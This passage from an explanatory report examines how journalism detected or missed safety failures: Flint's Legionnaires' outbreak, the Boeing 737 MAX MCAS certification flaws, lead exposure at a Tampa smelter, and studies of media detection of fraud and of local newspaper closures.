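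The switch back did not end the danger, because the river water had already damaged the pipes. The city and the campaigners who had sued it confirmed only in July 2025 that workers had replaced all the lead service lines covered by their settlement, according to the State of Michigan's *Flint water system marks ninth year of compliance* (2025).

### The outbreak that officials kept quiet

Reporters did much worse at detecting Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia that people usually catch by breathing in droplets of contaminated water. According to Jackson, an outbreak in and around Flint after the switch killed at least 12 people and made 79 others ill. The county normally had a dozen cases a year or fewer. The *Flint Journal* later established through records requests that city, county and state officials had investigated and argued for 15 months without telling the public that the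 river water might be involved.

Davis and colleagues found that the way officials managed the river water may have contributed to the outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease, but that the cause was still uncertain in March 2016. Even without knowing the cause, officials could have told doctors to test pneumonia patients for the disease and advised vulnerable people to take precautions.

The press missed the outbreak of Legionnaires' disease even though it was covering Flint's water almost every week. One likely reason is that residents could photograph brown water and send a sample to a laboratory, but a family with one case of pneumonia had no way of knowing about the others. The health agencies had the case numbers, but nobody leaked them to a reporter in time.

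## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 to 2019

Boeing introduced the 737 MAX, a passenger jet, in 2017. Two of these planes crashed within five months, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Dominic Gates of the *Seattle Times* discovered that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft designs, had relied on a flawed safety analysis by Boeing. He sent his findings to Boeing and the FAA four days before the second crash, and the newspaper published them a week after the crash. Boeing and the FAA already knew most of what he had found, so publishing sooner might not have prevented the second crash.

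### Software to correct the feel of the controls

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward on the wing. In wind-tunnel tests in 2012, Boeing's engineers found that this made the nose pitch up during an extreme banked turn, which test pilots must fly but passengers will probably never experience. The pilot's control column could suddenly go slack, whereas federal rules require its resistance to change smoothly. The *Seattle Times* described these tests in June 2019, in one of the articles that won it a Pulitzer Prize the next year. The engineers first tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did too little, so they used software that swivels the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to raise the tail and lower the nose.

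The first version of MCAS acted only when both the G-force and the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, were high. It could move the stabilizer at most 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, pilots noticed the same slackness at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight. The stabilizer has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the G-force condition, because G-forces are not high in slow flight.

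After these changes, a single faulty sensor could set MCAS off. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the pilots corrected the stabilizer's movement, MCAS could activate again. Two uncorrected activations were enough to move the stabilizer to its maximum nose-down position, about 4.7 degrees from level flight.

The Seattle Times' *Two tragic flights, 12 problems* (2019) reconstructs both crashes. On Lion Air Flight 610, the left sensor was already giving wrong readings as the plane taxied. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the first officer apparently took over and made only brief corrections. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the sensor failed just after takeoff, possibly because a bird hit it, and gave an absurd reading of 74.5 degrees. By then Boeing had issued instructions for this emergency, and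 the crew followed them by cutting electric power to the stabilizer. But the stabilizer was already tilted, and the force of the air made it too hard to move by hand. The pilots turned the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane hit the ground 23 seconds later.

### Boeing's engineers as the FAA's inspectors

The FAA has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do part of its certification work. Until 2004, the FAA appointed these engineers at Boeing, and they reported to the FAA's technical staff. Under the system that followed, Boeing appointed them and they reported to its managers. Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators in March 2019 that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A former Boeing engineer who had done such work on the MAX told the *Seattle Times* that the extra employees and money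 were unnecessary, because the FAA could leave the same engineers in place and supervise them itself.

Delegation went further as the MAX fell behind schedule. A former FAA engineer said that, halfway through certification, managers told the safety team it had kept too much work for itself. When the team ran out of time to review a document, managers sometimes signed it themselves or returned it to Boeing for review. Fred Stong, who had certified electrical systems at Boeing, gave a different account, saying that nobody would have dared to pressure him.

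The work the FAA delegated included the safety analysis of MCAS. In The Pulitzer Prizes' *'Former Boeing People' and Readers 'Were Universally Angry at What We Had Uncovered'*, Gates recalls learning that many of the FAA staff who certified the MAX had never heard of MCAS before the first crash. The agency also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing had a commercial reason to want this, since it was selling the MAX as a plane that existing 737 pilots could fly with little extra training. A former employee said Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator sessions. Pilots instead received about an hour of iPad training that did not mention MCAS.

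### Nineteen weeks between the crashes

| Date | Event | Time from second crash |
|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2018 | Lion Air Flight 610 crashes, killing 189 people | 19 weeks before |
| November 6 and 7 | Boeing, then the FAA, warn of faulty sensor readings without naming MCAS | almost 18 weeks before |
| November 10 | Boeing describes MCAS to airlines | 17 weeks before |
| November 12 | *Seattle Times* reports that pilots had not been told of the system | 17 weeks before |
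| December 3 | FAA staff estimate the risk of further crashes | 14 weeks before |
| December 17 | Boeing defends MCAS in a presentation to the FAA | 12 weeks before |
| March 6, 2019 | Gates sends his findings to Boeing and the FAA | 4 days before |
| March 10 | Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashes, killing 157 people | |
| March 13 | FAA grounds the MAX | 3 days after |
| March 17 | *Seattle Times* publishes Gates's investigation | 1 week after |

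*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, describes how, in the weeks after the first crash, the FAA named MCAS in a draft of its emergency directive but then removed the reference. The FAA later explained that an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots. Boeing described the system only after airlines pressed for information. Gates reported on November 12 that American pilots had known nothing about MCAS, and the *Wall Street Journal* published a similar story the next day.

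The press had therefore made MCAS public almost four months before the second crash. But these stories were mainly about what Boeing had kept from pilots, and the obvious remedy was to tell them, which Boeing had begun to do. Whether anyone should be flying the plane received much less attention. On November 27, angry representatives of American Airlines' pilots met Boeing officials, one of whom said a software fix might take about six weeks. The MAX kept flying, and by March airlines had 387 of the planes.

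### The flaws in the safety analysis

In his March 17 story, Gates identified three flaws in Boeing's System Safety Analysis, the document the company gave the FAA to show that MCAS was safe.

First, the document gave the original limit of 0.6 degrees, while the finished software could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far. An FAA engineer told Gates that the agency and foreign regulators had all believed the lower figure. Boeing later said it had briefed the FAA on the low-speed version several times. Both accounts may be true, because an international panel of regulators found that disconnected groups within the agency had received information about MCAS in fragments.

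Second, Boeing had not considered what would happen if MCAS kept restarting. The limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer applied to each activation rather than to the total movement. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, said this gave the system "unlimited authority" over the stabilizer.

The third flaw concerned the hazard rating, which determines how reliable a system has to be. A "major" failure may distress people on board but should not kill them. Its probability must be below one in 100,000, and one sensor is normally enough. A "hazardous" failure could seriously injure or kill a few people, so its probability must be below one in 10 million, and the system usually needs two sensors. In his opening summary, Gates wrote that Boeing had rated an MCAS failure as hazardous, which should have ruled out a single sensor.

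The same story also reported that Boeing had applied the hazardous rating only to a failure during an extreme banked turn and had rated a failure in normal flight as major. Gates's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system* explains how the company then justified relying on one sensor. Boeing put the chance of a MAX entering such a turn at one in 1,000 and the chance of an MCAS failure at less than one in 100,000. The product was less than one in 100 million, well within the limit for a hazardous failure. The international panel objected that this was not standard practice. An FAA engineer compared it to calculating the risk of an engine failing in icy conditions. Engineers do not lower that estimate to account for how rare ice is, because a plane will certainly meet ice sooner or later.

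The rating for normal flight was the more serious mistake, because both planes crashed in normal flight. Boeing had calculated the effect of a single movement of 0.6 degrees, and of one lasting three seconds, or 0.81 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second. The FAA's guidance allowed a pilot three seconds to recognise the problem and begin to respond. In the simulator, Boeing's pilots had dealt with only one push of the nose, without the alarms that a broken sensor would also set off. The March story was therefore right that the analysis could not justify a single sensor, though its summary emphasised the hazardous rating rather than the rating for normal flight.

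### A specialist in Boeing's home city

Gates, a former mathematics teacher, had covered aerospace for the *Seattle Times* for about 16 years. Boeing builds the 737 near Seattle, and the FAA office that certifies its planes is there too. In CJR's *Local reporter flagged Boeing safety issues days before Ethiopia crash* (2019), Gates said he had sources "aerospace reporters elsewhere can only dream about", including people at Boeing, its suppliers, its unions and the local FAA office. The newspaper also had a business reason to keep an aerospace specialist, because it needed to offer readers Boeing news they could not get elsewhere.

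At first, Gates's FAA sources had concerns about MCAS but no direct knowledge of it. Then an engineer told him that the certification document gave a much lower limit than the one Boeing had announced after the Lion Air crash. Gates decided he could not publish this without seeing the document. Several months later, a source met him in secret and showed him the relevant passage.

The story was much stronger than one based on anonymous criticism because both of the conflicting figures came from Boeing, one from before the crash and one from after it. Gates's sources at the FAA and elsewhere withheld their names to protect their jobs, and readers could not judge whether they held a grudge. A general reporter might have obtained the same passage without realising that a difference of about two degrees could invalidate the hazard rating.

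The story also needed reporters from outside the aviation beat. The paper's editors gave Gates a team in which only one reporter had covered aviation, and the team found more sources through LinkedIn and cold calls. A specialist reporter can become too close to the industry, as a regulator can. Gates told KNKX, a public radio station, that he liked the people at Boeing and that his expertise came from talking to them. There is no sign that this softened his reporting, but a beat reporter who loses such sources may have little to write about.

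Gates was also cautious after the second crash, and on March 11 he suggested postponing the story because the Ethiopian plane might have crashed for a different reason. The team went ahead only after learning that the two flight paths were similar and that investigators had found the tail in its full nose-down position. Boeing replied on March 16 that the story contained "some significant mischaracterizations", but did not identify any. The FAA said it had followed its standard process and had been too busy that week to answer detailed questions.

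### What Boeing and the FAA already knew

Five weeks after the Lion Air crash, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, the MAX would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The House committee put that lifetime at 30 years, so the estimate implied about one crash every two years. The staff presented the estimate to a review board on December 11, and the agency allowed the plane to keep flying.

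The FAA would have seen less danger in the short term than this average suggests. Its estimate was for a fleet of 4,800 planes, but only 387 were flying by March 2019, and the agency expected a fix by July. If risk were proportional to the number of planes, a fleet of 387 would have a fatal crash about once in 25 years, but the next one came 14 weeks after the estimate.

A single early crash could be bad luck, but there was already good reason to doubt another FAA assumption, that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. Two crews had faced the fault on successive flights of the same Lion Air plane, and one had crashed. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing could find no record of telling the FAA about this test.

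Boeing stated several times in its 43-slide presentation of December 17 that there had been "No process violation or non-compliance" in certifying MCAS. But Boeing acknowledged that it had not updated the safety analysis to match the final design. Its engineers had discussed repeated activation with test pilots in June 2016 and decided that it was no worse than a single activation, but they had not recorded this in the certification papers. Boeing argued that a new analysis would have reached the same result because the crew would still be expected to save the plane. The presentation did not address whether the MAX should stay in service.

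The FAA did not start asking detailed questions about MCAS until January 2019, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737*. Its staff then drafted a review noting that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood the system from Boeing's information. The February 8 draft still found no breach of the rules. Six days later, Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, briefed two leading members of the House committee, and the FAA described the Lion Air crash to them as a "one-off". Boeing and the FAA were both concerned with whether Boeing had followed the rules, although the safety of the plane was the more urgent question.

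### Could the story have prevented the second crash?

MPR News' *Newspaper told FAA of Boeing jet problems before crash* (2019) called the timing of Gates's questions the most shocking thing about his investigation. In KLCC's *'Seattle Times' Questions Certification Process Of Boeing's 737 Max*, NPR's Steve Inskeep asked Gates whether he had alerted Boeing before the second crash. Gates played down the timing, answering that he "wasn't telling Boeing anything they didn't know" and that asking for comment was his normal practice. Boeing had been working on a fix since the Lion Air crash. The new software would compare both sensors, act only once and move the stabilizer less, correcting all three flaws Gates had found.

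Some FAA managers may have learned more from Gates's questions than Boeing did. But to prevent the crash, those managers would have had to read the questions, accept the criticism of their own work and ground an aircraft used by 59 airlines, all between Wednesday and Sunday. Their behaviour after the crash makes it very hard to believe they would have done so. By March 12, China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX, but Elwell announced that evening that the FAA had found "no basis" for doing so. The FAA grounded the MAX the next day, after Boeing showed it that the two flights had followed similar paths and that a part from the wreckage was in a position that would have allowed MCAS to operate.

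According to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had waited for more detailed data and had not overruled its own staff. This helps explain the delay, but it also shows how much proof the agency wanted. Since a second crash did not lead the FAA to ground the plane within two days, a reporter's questions were very unlikely to do so in four.

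Publishing on March 6, without waiting for a reply, would probably not have helped either. Other countries acted before the FAA, but only after a second plane had crashed. A story in December or January would have had a better chance, because regulators abroad would have had time to compare Boeing's figures and demand an explanation, but Gates did not have the document by then. People at Boeing and the FAA did, and they had the authority and the time to act.

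### What the reporting changed

The grounding came four days before Gates's story, so the story cannot have caused it. It more plausibly influenced the inquiries that followed. On March 19, two days after publication, Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao asked the inspector general for a history of the MAX's certification. Several members of Congress made similar requests that also covered the delegation of work to Boeing, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General (2020). Some audit was almost inevitable after two crashes, but the *Seattle Times* gave investigators the more specific question of why the FAA had approved an analysis that did not match the plane. In 2021, the inspector general confirmed that FAA engineers had not fully understood MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

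Congress also found important evidence that was not in Gates's March story. The House committee opened its investigation within days of the second crash and collected about 600,000 pages of records, including the 2012 simulator test and the FAA's estimate of further crashes. The committee's Republicans called the resulting report "partisan" (Airline Weekly, *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*), but many of its findings rest on Boeing's and the FAA's own documents. The Senate Commerce Committee began a separate inquiry after whistleblowers contacted its staff in April 2019.

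In 2020, Gates said the system of delegation remained essentially unchanged. That September, the House committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said he would soon propose a law on aircraft certification, according to Raw Story's *US House probe of 737 MAX finds 'disturbing pattern' of Boeing failures* (2020). Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December. The *Seattle Times* had helped make delegation a political issue, and some members of Congress wanted to reverse the changes it had described. But the deaths of 346 people would have put great pressure on Congress to act even without the newspaper's reporting.

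### Why nobody reported the flaw before the first crash

The MAX carried passengers for 17 months before the Lion Air crash, and no reporter exposed the danger of MCAS in that time. Pilots had never heard of the system, so they could not complain about it, and most of the FAA's engineers could not have explained it. In June 2016, a Boeing engineer had asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague wrongly assured him that MCAS would shut down immediately.

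In about 2014, others at Boeing, including the engineer Curtis Ewbank, recommended a system that could have detected the false sensor readings, though they did not know that MCAS would need such a safeguard. Managers rejected it because of its cost and the training it might require. Ewbank described this in an internal complaint, but only seven weeks after the second crash. The *Seattle Times* reported the complaint in October 2019.

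Three unions representing FAA technical staff came closest to an early warning in a report they prepared in February 2017, a month before the agency certified the MAX. They objected to the way the FAA delegated its work and described how Boeing had removed an engineer from the programme after he insisted on stricter fire-safety tests. They also listed four design problems with the MAX's rudder cables, fuel-tank temperature, fireproofing and wiring. The *Seattle Times* obtained the report and wrote about it in May 2019. A reporter who had seen it two years earlier could have warned that Boeing had too much control over the approval of its own plane, but would not have found MCAS among the four problems.

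## The Tampa lead smelter, 2021

Gopher Resource, a Minnesota company, owns a factory in Tampa, Florida, that recovers lead from used car batteries. *POISONED*, a *Tampa Bay Times* series (Johnson, Woolington and Murray, 2021), reported that hundreds of the factory's workers had spent years in dangerously contaminated air. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, had not visited for almost five years, but its inspectors arrived 12 days after the first article. Lead dust injures people gradually, unlike the 737 MAX crashes, which killed everyone on board within minutes of takeoff, so any reduction in the dust could still spare workers some harm.

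### Lead dust in an enclosed plant

The plant is Florida's only lead smelter. Machines crush batteries, drain the acid and separate the lead from the plastic. Workers then melt the metal, purify it and pour it into blocks for sale. According to the Tampa Bay Times' *POISONED Part 1*, more than 300 people, many of them Black or immigrants, worked there in 2021 for about $20 an hour and sizeable bonuses.

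When Gopher bought the smelter in 2006, it was partly open to the air, and breezes carried some of the dust outside. Two years later, the EPA cut the amount of lead it allowed in outdoor air by 90 percent. In 2012, Gopher finished a new, enclosed building with more than four times the old capacity. Woolington, Johnson and Murray (2021) found in *POISONED Part 2* that the ventilation had problems before construction ended and that trapping lead inside the building made the air there worse. Gopher later removed some of the exhaust hoods meant to capture fumes. The rule that protected the neighbours thus indirectly increased the danger to workers, though better ventilation could have protected both.

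Workers breathe in or swallow lead dust, and the lead passes into their blood. The body stores some of it in the bones, as it does calcium, and the bones can release it for decades. Lead can raise blood pressure and damage the heart and kidneys. These illnesses are common and have many causes, so a worker who falls ill can rarely prove that lead was the cause.

Some workers also carried dust home on their shoes and in their cars. The reporters identified 16 children with lead in their blood whose parents worked at the factory. Much of the evidence linking these cases to the factory came from workers' accounts of what doctors or health officials had told them. In one family, however, county records listed the factory's dust as the source. The family's baby had 34 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, more than many of the men who worked at the furnaces.

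### Analysing the company's own measurements

OSHA requires smelters to test workers' blood and to measure airborne lead with monitors attached to workers' clothing. The reporters obtained more than 300 of Gopher's air samples, taken between 2007 and 2019, and blood tests of more than 500 employees from 2014 to 2018. They also interviewed more than 80 current and former workers, 20 of whom shared medical records. The reporters investigated for 18 months before the first article appeared. According to the Tampa Bay Times' *2021 Impact Report*, they built databases by hand from internal documents and became certified lead inspectors.

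This training mattered because a single blood test, as in Flint, mainly showed recent exposure, not the amount of lead stored in the bones. The reporters combined 182 blood tests from Prospere Dumeus, who had worked at the plant for 32 years, to estimate that his skeleton held between 420,000 and 840,000 micrograms of lead. Two doctors checked the calculation. Dumeus died in 2019, aged 56, of heart and kidney disease and complications from a brain injury. The reporters acknowledged that he had also smoked and had high blood pressure.

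Their main findings came from comparing Gopher's records with legal and medical limits:

| Measurement | Benchmark | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in air (micrograms per cubic metre) | 50, the federal limit averaged over eight hours | 172,655 in June 2014 and over 200,000 in March 2015, both in the dust-collection area |
| Furnace air samples | Protection limit of most workers' respirators | 26% above it from 2007 to 2019, and 46% in 2019 |
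| Workers' average blood lead (micrograms per decilitre) | 5, the level the CDC considered elevated | Nine in ten workers above it |
| Individual blood tests | 25, OSHA's trigger for an inspection | More than 450 at or above it from 2014 to 2018 |

High air readings mattered even when workers wore respirators, because respirators protect only up to a certain concentration. According to a company letter published by the Tampa Bay Times, one worker's respirator protected him only up to 2,500 micrograms per cubic metre, 50 times the legal limit. In 2017, Gopher's own consultants found a worker in air at 436 times the limit, more than eight times what his respirator could handle. By September 2019, only four of more than 200 workers on a company list had stronger respirators.

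The reporters also compared Tampa with Gopher's other smelter, in Eagan, Minnesota. In 2013 and 2014, the average air reading in Tampa's furnace department was six times Eagan's. The Eagan plant also exceeded the federal limit, but its lower readings showed that Gopher could run a much cleaner furnace.

These findings are strong because they rest on Gopher's own measurements, which the company had no reason to exaggerate. The evidence on illness is weaker. At least 14 current and former workers had suffered heart attacks, cardiac arrests or strokes within five years, all before the age of 60. The reporters did not compare this number with the rate among similar people in other hot, physically demanding jobs, so it is unclear how many of these illnesses lead caused. But ten medical experts who reviewed the findings said the lead levels in workers' blood were high enough to affect their health.

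### Why OSHA did not act

OSHA had an early opportunity to deal with the dust. In 2010 it dropped charges that Gopher had overexposed workers to lead and settled for a $750 fine over ventilation and missing warning signs, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Key dates in the history of Florida’s only lead smelter*. Its inspectors returned several times after complaints, and Woolington and colleagues describe serious mistakes on three occasions:

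- In March 2012, after workers complained of sulfur dioxide, a toxic gas produced by smelting, the inspector tested for sulfuric acid instead and found none.
- In December 2014, an inspector looked at a year of the company's air data, then gave Gopher a week's notice before taking her own samples. An employee said managers chose who would wear the monitors.
- In June 2016, an inspector responded to another complaint about sulfur dioxide but tested only the air outside the building.

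The 2014 visit was the best opportunity, because the company's data regularly showed lead at dozens or hundreds of times the legal limit. The inspector's highest reading was 738 micrograms per cubic metre, almost 15 times the limit. Ten days earlier, Gopher had recorded levels nearly 20 times higher than hers. OSHA issued no citation, reasoning that the company was trying to control the lead. Respirators may partly explain the decision, since one that worked up to 2,500 micrograms would have been enough for the air she measured, though not for many of the readings in Gopher's files.

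OSHA had no contact with the plant after 2016, even though its own programme called for inspections. A 2008 directive required one if even a single worker had 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. OSHA said it had not known about any of Gopher's 450 or more tests at that level. The Tampa Bay Times' *Key facts about OSHA* explains that this was possible because companies had to collect air and blood measurements but did not have to send them to the agency. OSHA's Tampa office, about five miles from the smelter, also used a lottery to choose which lead businesses to inspect, and it had not drawn Gopher in recent years.

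The agency told the reporters that it sent inspectors to the most hazardous workplaces and that Gopher had not met its criteria. But it could not rank workplaces by danger without asking for their measurements. Before the Firestone recall, NHTSA had similarly waited for a trend in complaints before requesting the company's claims.

Reports from Florida's health department showed that Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa, had more adult lead poisoning than any other county in the state, and the smelter was a major reason. The Tampa Bay Times later suggested that states could require health departments to send high blood lead results to OSHA. That would have been simpler than relying on workers to complain, especially since some feared they would lose their jobs if they contacted OSHA.

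### The company's reply

The reporters sent Gopher their findings on February 16, 2021, five weeks before publication. Robinson, the company's chief operating officer, rejected them as inaccurate and unbalanced in his written reply, *Inquiries from the Tampa Bay Times* (2021). He said Gopher had invested more than $230 million in the plant and had cut average blood lead by more than half since 2006, to less than one-fifth of OSHA's standard for removing a worker from exposure. He also said OSHA rarely gave advance notice of inspections, so the company could not prepare for them.

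Robinson's figures do not conflict with most of the newspaper's findings. OSHA's removal standard was 60 micrograms per decilitre, so one-fifth of it would be 12, more than twice the level the CDC considered elevated. The standard dated from 1978, and its author, John Froines, told the reporters that it was too weak even then. An average could also hide higher levels among the workers at greatest risk. From 2014 to 2016, four in ten furnace workers averaged at least 20 micrograms.

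Gopher's bonuses made its blood results harder to interpret, because a lower result did not always mean that a worker had breathed in less lead. In 2012 the company paid workers $330 if they had less than 17 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and it later based bonuses on the average across employees. Some workers took pills to remove metals from their bodies, and one supervisor described weeks of intravenous treatment to earn a promotion. Robinson said the company strongly discouraged unsafe methods of lowering blood lead.

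He objected most to the claim about children. He said Gopher knew of no case in which the health department had identified, or a venous blood test had confirmed, an unsafe lead level in an employee's child that was attributable to the plant. The county records on the baby and her siblings are evidence against this, but they do not establish that the company knew of them.

After publication, Gopher called the reporting "false and misleading" but welcomed an OSHA inspection, according to Batteries International's *Gopher Resource rejects 'false and misleading' local newspaper report* (2021). The inspection tested both sides' claims more independently than either side could.

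### The inspection and what followed

Two members of Congress, Kathy Castor and Charlie Crist, pressed for action after the first articles, and OSHA's inspection began on April 5. Gopher had already started making changes. It replaced a sludge-covered floor, fitted mats to suck lead dust from workers' shoes and worked on the ventilation, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Tampa Lead Factory Incurs More Problems*. But late that May, the newspaper reported that a worker's video showed fumes still pouring from the furnace.

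On September 30, OSHA cited Gopher for 44 violations. Johnson, Woolington and Murray (2021), in *OSHA Fines Tampa Lead Factory $319,000*, reported that inspectors had found hundreds of times the permitted amount of lead in the air around furnace workers, and dust in the lunch and locker rooms. The inspectors' own measurements thus confirmed the central finding. OSHA proposed $319,876 in penalties and called the failure to provide adequate respirators a willful violation (*US Department of Labor finds Tampa smelter willfully exposed workers*, 2021). Gopher said the finding of a willful violation relied on inaccurate data, but did not explain how. It also said it had carried out most of OSHA's recommendations.

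The county's environmental regulator also inspected the plant, found more than two dozen possible violations, and proposed a further penalty of $518,173 and an independent review of the ventilation (Johnson, Woolington and Murray, 2022, *Tampa Lead Factory Faces $518,000 Fine for Environmental Violations*). In the third part of the series, published in December 2021, the reporters found that Gopher had lowered its emissions on days when it knew the county was monitoring the air outside. The county then doubled its sampling and made the schedule random.

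In February 2022, a sample near the plant contained more than five times the federal limit for lead, and the county issued its first air pollution warning for the metal. WTSP's *Air pollution notice lifted near Tampa recycling plant after lead levels decline* reports that the county later lifted the warning. The county might have found the high level under its old sampling schedule, but Gopher could no longer plan around the sampling days.

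Former workers brought a class action in 2021 whose claims closely followed the newspaper's findings. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Before latest pollution problem, Eagan lead recycler settled $30 million suit* (2025) reports that the settlement became final in March 2025, without an admission of fault. The settlement covers workers at both plants, their families and people who lived within a mile of either plant between 2000 and 2024. It is more than 90 times the penalty OSHA proposed for Gopher. The case may also have made other employers more careful, an effect researchers have tried to measure with data on workplace violations (see "When reporting gives early warning").

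Gopher still had the Tampa plant in July 2025. That year, Minnesota regulators accused the company of exceeding outdoor lead limits at Eagan between January and March, although they said it had since fixed the problem. Batteries International's *Gopher marks 80 years milestone with pledge to boost R&D* (2026) describes Gopher's plans to expand its research because of rising demand. Only recent air and blood measurements could show how much lead Tampa's workers now breathe, since neither the settlement nor Gopher's continued growth is evidence of their exposure.

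### Warning people who are already exposed

The series correctly identified a safety failure, because OSHA's own measurements showed that the plant was still dangerous after the articles appeared. It probably prompted the inspection, since OSHA had considered Gopher a low priority until then. Workers could already see the dust, and managers had measured it. The reporters connected those measurements to the workers' health and made the results public.

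Assigning a lead time is harder here than in the Boeing case because lead harms each worker at a different rate. The warning came too late for Dumeus, and lead already stored in someone's bones remains there after the air improves. But people who still worked at the plant could avoid absorbing more. New employees had even more to gain. The reporters found pre-employment blood tests for 11 former workers, and all 11 had more lead in their blood within weeks of starting.

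Workers kept breathing the dust while the reporters investigated. If OSHA had acted on the company data its inspector saw in December 2014, workers might have had cleaner air more than six years earlier. Some did learn of the danger before publication, because the reporters explained their medical records to them. Johnson told Frontline, the public television programme that supported the series, that the journalists were among the first to tell workers what their lab reports meant.

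## When reporting gives early warning: the cases compared and the statistics

The Tampa series helped Gopher's workers because it brought inspectors to their plant. It may also have led other employers to clean up before a reporter investigated them. The first effect is detection, which means finding a hazard that already exists, and the second is deterrence, in which a company prevents or removes a hazard because it fears being exposed. A newspaper can have either effect without the other. Researchers know much more about deterrence, because they can count fines and emissions at thousands of sites but have no list of undiscovered hazards.

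### Who uncovers corporate fraud

The most useful count of who detects wrongdoing concerns financial fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to identify who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17 percent of the cases, the media 13 percent, regulators outside finance 13 percent, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator responsible for such fraud, 7 percent.

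When the researchers weighted each case by its fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24 percent. They concluded that reporters mainly get involved in the biggest frauds. But a few very large cases can change a weighted share a great deal, and the cases they credited to the press included the energy company Enron. Dyck and his co-authors credited that case to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the Enron executive most people think of as the whistleblower, because the newspaper had started the chain of events before she came forward.

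The study credited the media only when a story did not attribute its information to any source, even an unnamed employee. Employees may still have secretly tipped off some of those reporters, so their true share could be higher and the media's lower. The study also covers corporate fraud rather than safety failures. Fraud at a listed company eventually hurts investors, who can sue, whereas a worker with kidney disease may never connect it with the factory.

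Journalists who exposed a fraud were more likely to move to a better job than comparable colleagues at the same publication. This gives reporters a reason to investigate, but mostly at companies that prospective employers know. Reporting on a dangerous valve at an obscure chemical plant helps a reporter's career less, unless the valve has killed people.

### When the local newspaper closes

The best evidence on deterrence comes from towns that lost a newspaper. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter) studied 33 American daily papers that closed between 2003 and 2015. It matched the closures with a database of penalties from 44 federal agencies, covering 26,450 violations at 10,647 facilities of listed companies. More than half of the violations concerned workplace safety or health.

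The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how violations changed at facilities near a closed newspaper, from three years before the closure to three years after, and subtracted the change at facilities where no paper had closed. Without that subtraction, the year-to-year changes in enforcement that happen everywhere could be mistaken for an effect of the closure. They also controlled for lasting differences between facilities and for trends within each state. After a closure, violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent.

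Heese and his co-authors took the gap between these percentages as a sign that the violations had become more serious. The numbers also fit a simpler explanation. Most facilities have no penalty in most years, so the researchers analysed the natural logarithm of one plus each number, which leaves a zero at zero. On this scale, a facility that goes from no violations to one rises by 0.69, and a facility that goes from no penalty to the median penalty of $15,375 rises by 9.64. The estimated effects of a closure were 0.0106 for violations and 0.152 for penalties:

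- 0.0106 ÷ 0.69 = 0.015
- 0.152 ÷ 9.64 = 0.016

Both results are therefore consistent with about 1.5 more facilities in every 100 receiving one ordinary penalty each year. For the study's separate comparison of closely matched facilities, the same rough conversion gives a rise from a little over 6 penalised facilities in 100 to a little over 7. The effect is more noticeable than 1.1 percent suggests, but it doesn't show that any individual offence became worse.

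The dollar estimate is less reliable. The researchers calculated that a closure affected 41 facilities on average and added about $1.24 million to their combined penalties over three years. But that amount is 15.2 percent of the average penalties for 41 facilities in a single year, so it appears to be a one-year figure. The average is also a poor guide to a typical facility, because at least nine in ten yearly records show no penalty and one shows $2.6 billion.

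The study offers fairly good evidence that local decline does not explain both the newspaper closures and the lower safety standards. Facilities near the closures had followed the same trend as the others beforehand, and the effect appeared mainly in counties with few other papers and at companies that local papers had covered heavily. Another check used the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers but had no obvious direct effect on factory safety. This check adds little, because Craigslist's arrival raised the estimated chance of a closure by less than half a percentage point, and that estimate was barely distinguishable from zero.

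Recorded violations probably understate the increase in misconduct, because agencies record only what they detect. Suppose a county has 100 offences a year and inspectors, helped by newspaper reports, catch 30 percent of them. The paper closes, offences rise to 120, and inspectors now catch only 25 percent. They record 30 offences in both years, although misconduct has risen by a fifth. If inspectors looked harder after a paper closed, the records could instead overstate the increase, but the study found no significant change in the number of OSHA inspections.

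Emissions data avoid part of this problem because companies have to report their toxic releases even when these are legal. Among the 862 facilities with such reports, releases rose by about 18 percent after a closure. Companies supply these figures themselves, but a company that feared scrutiny less would have had little reason to start exaggerating its pollution.

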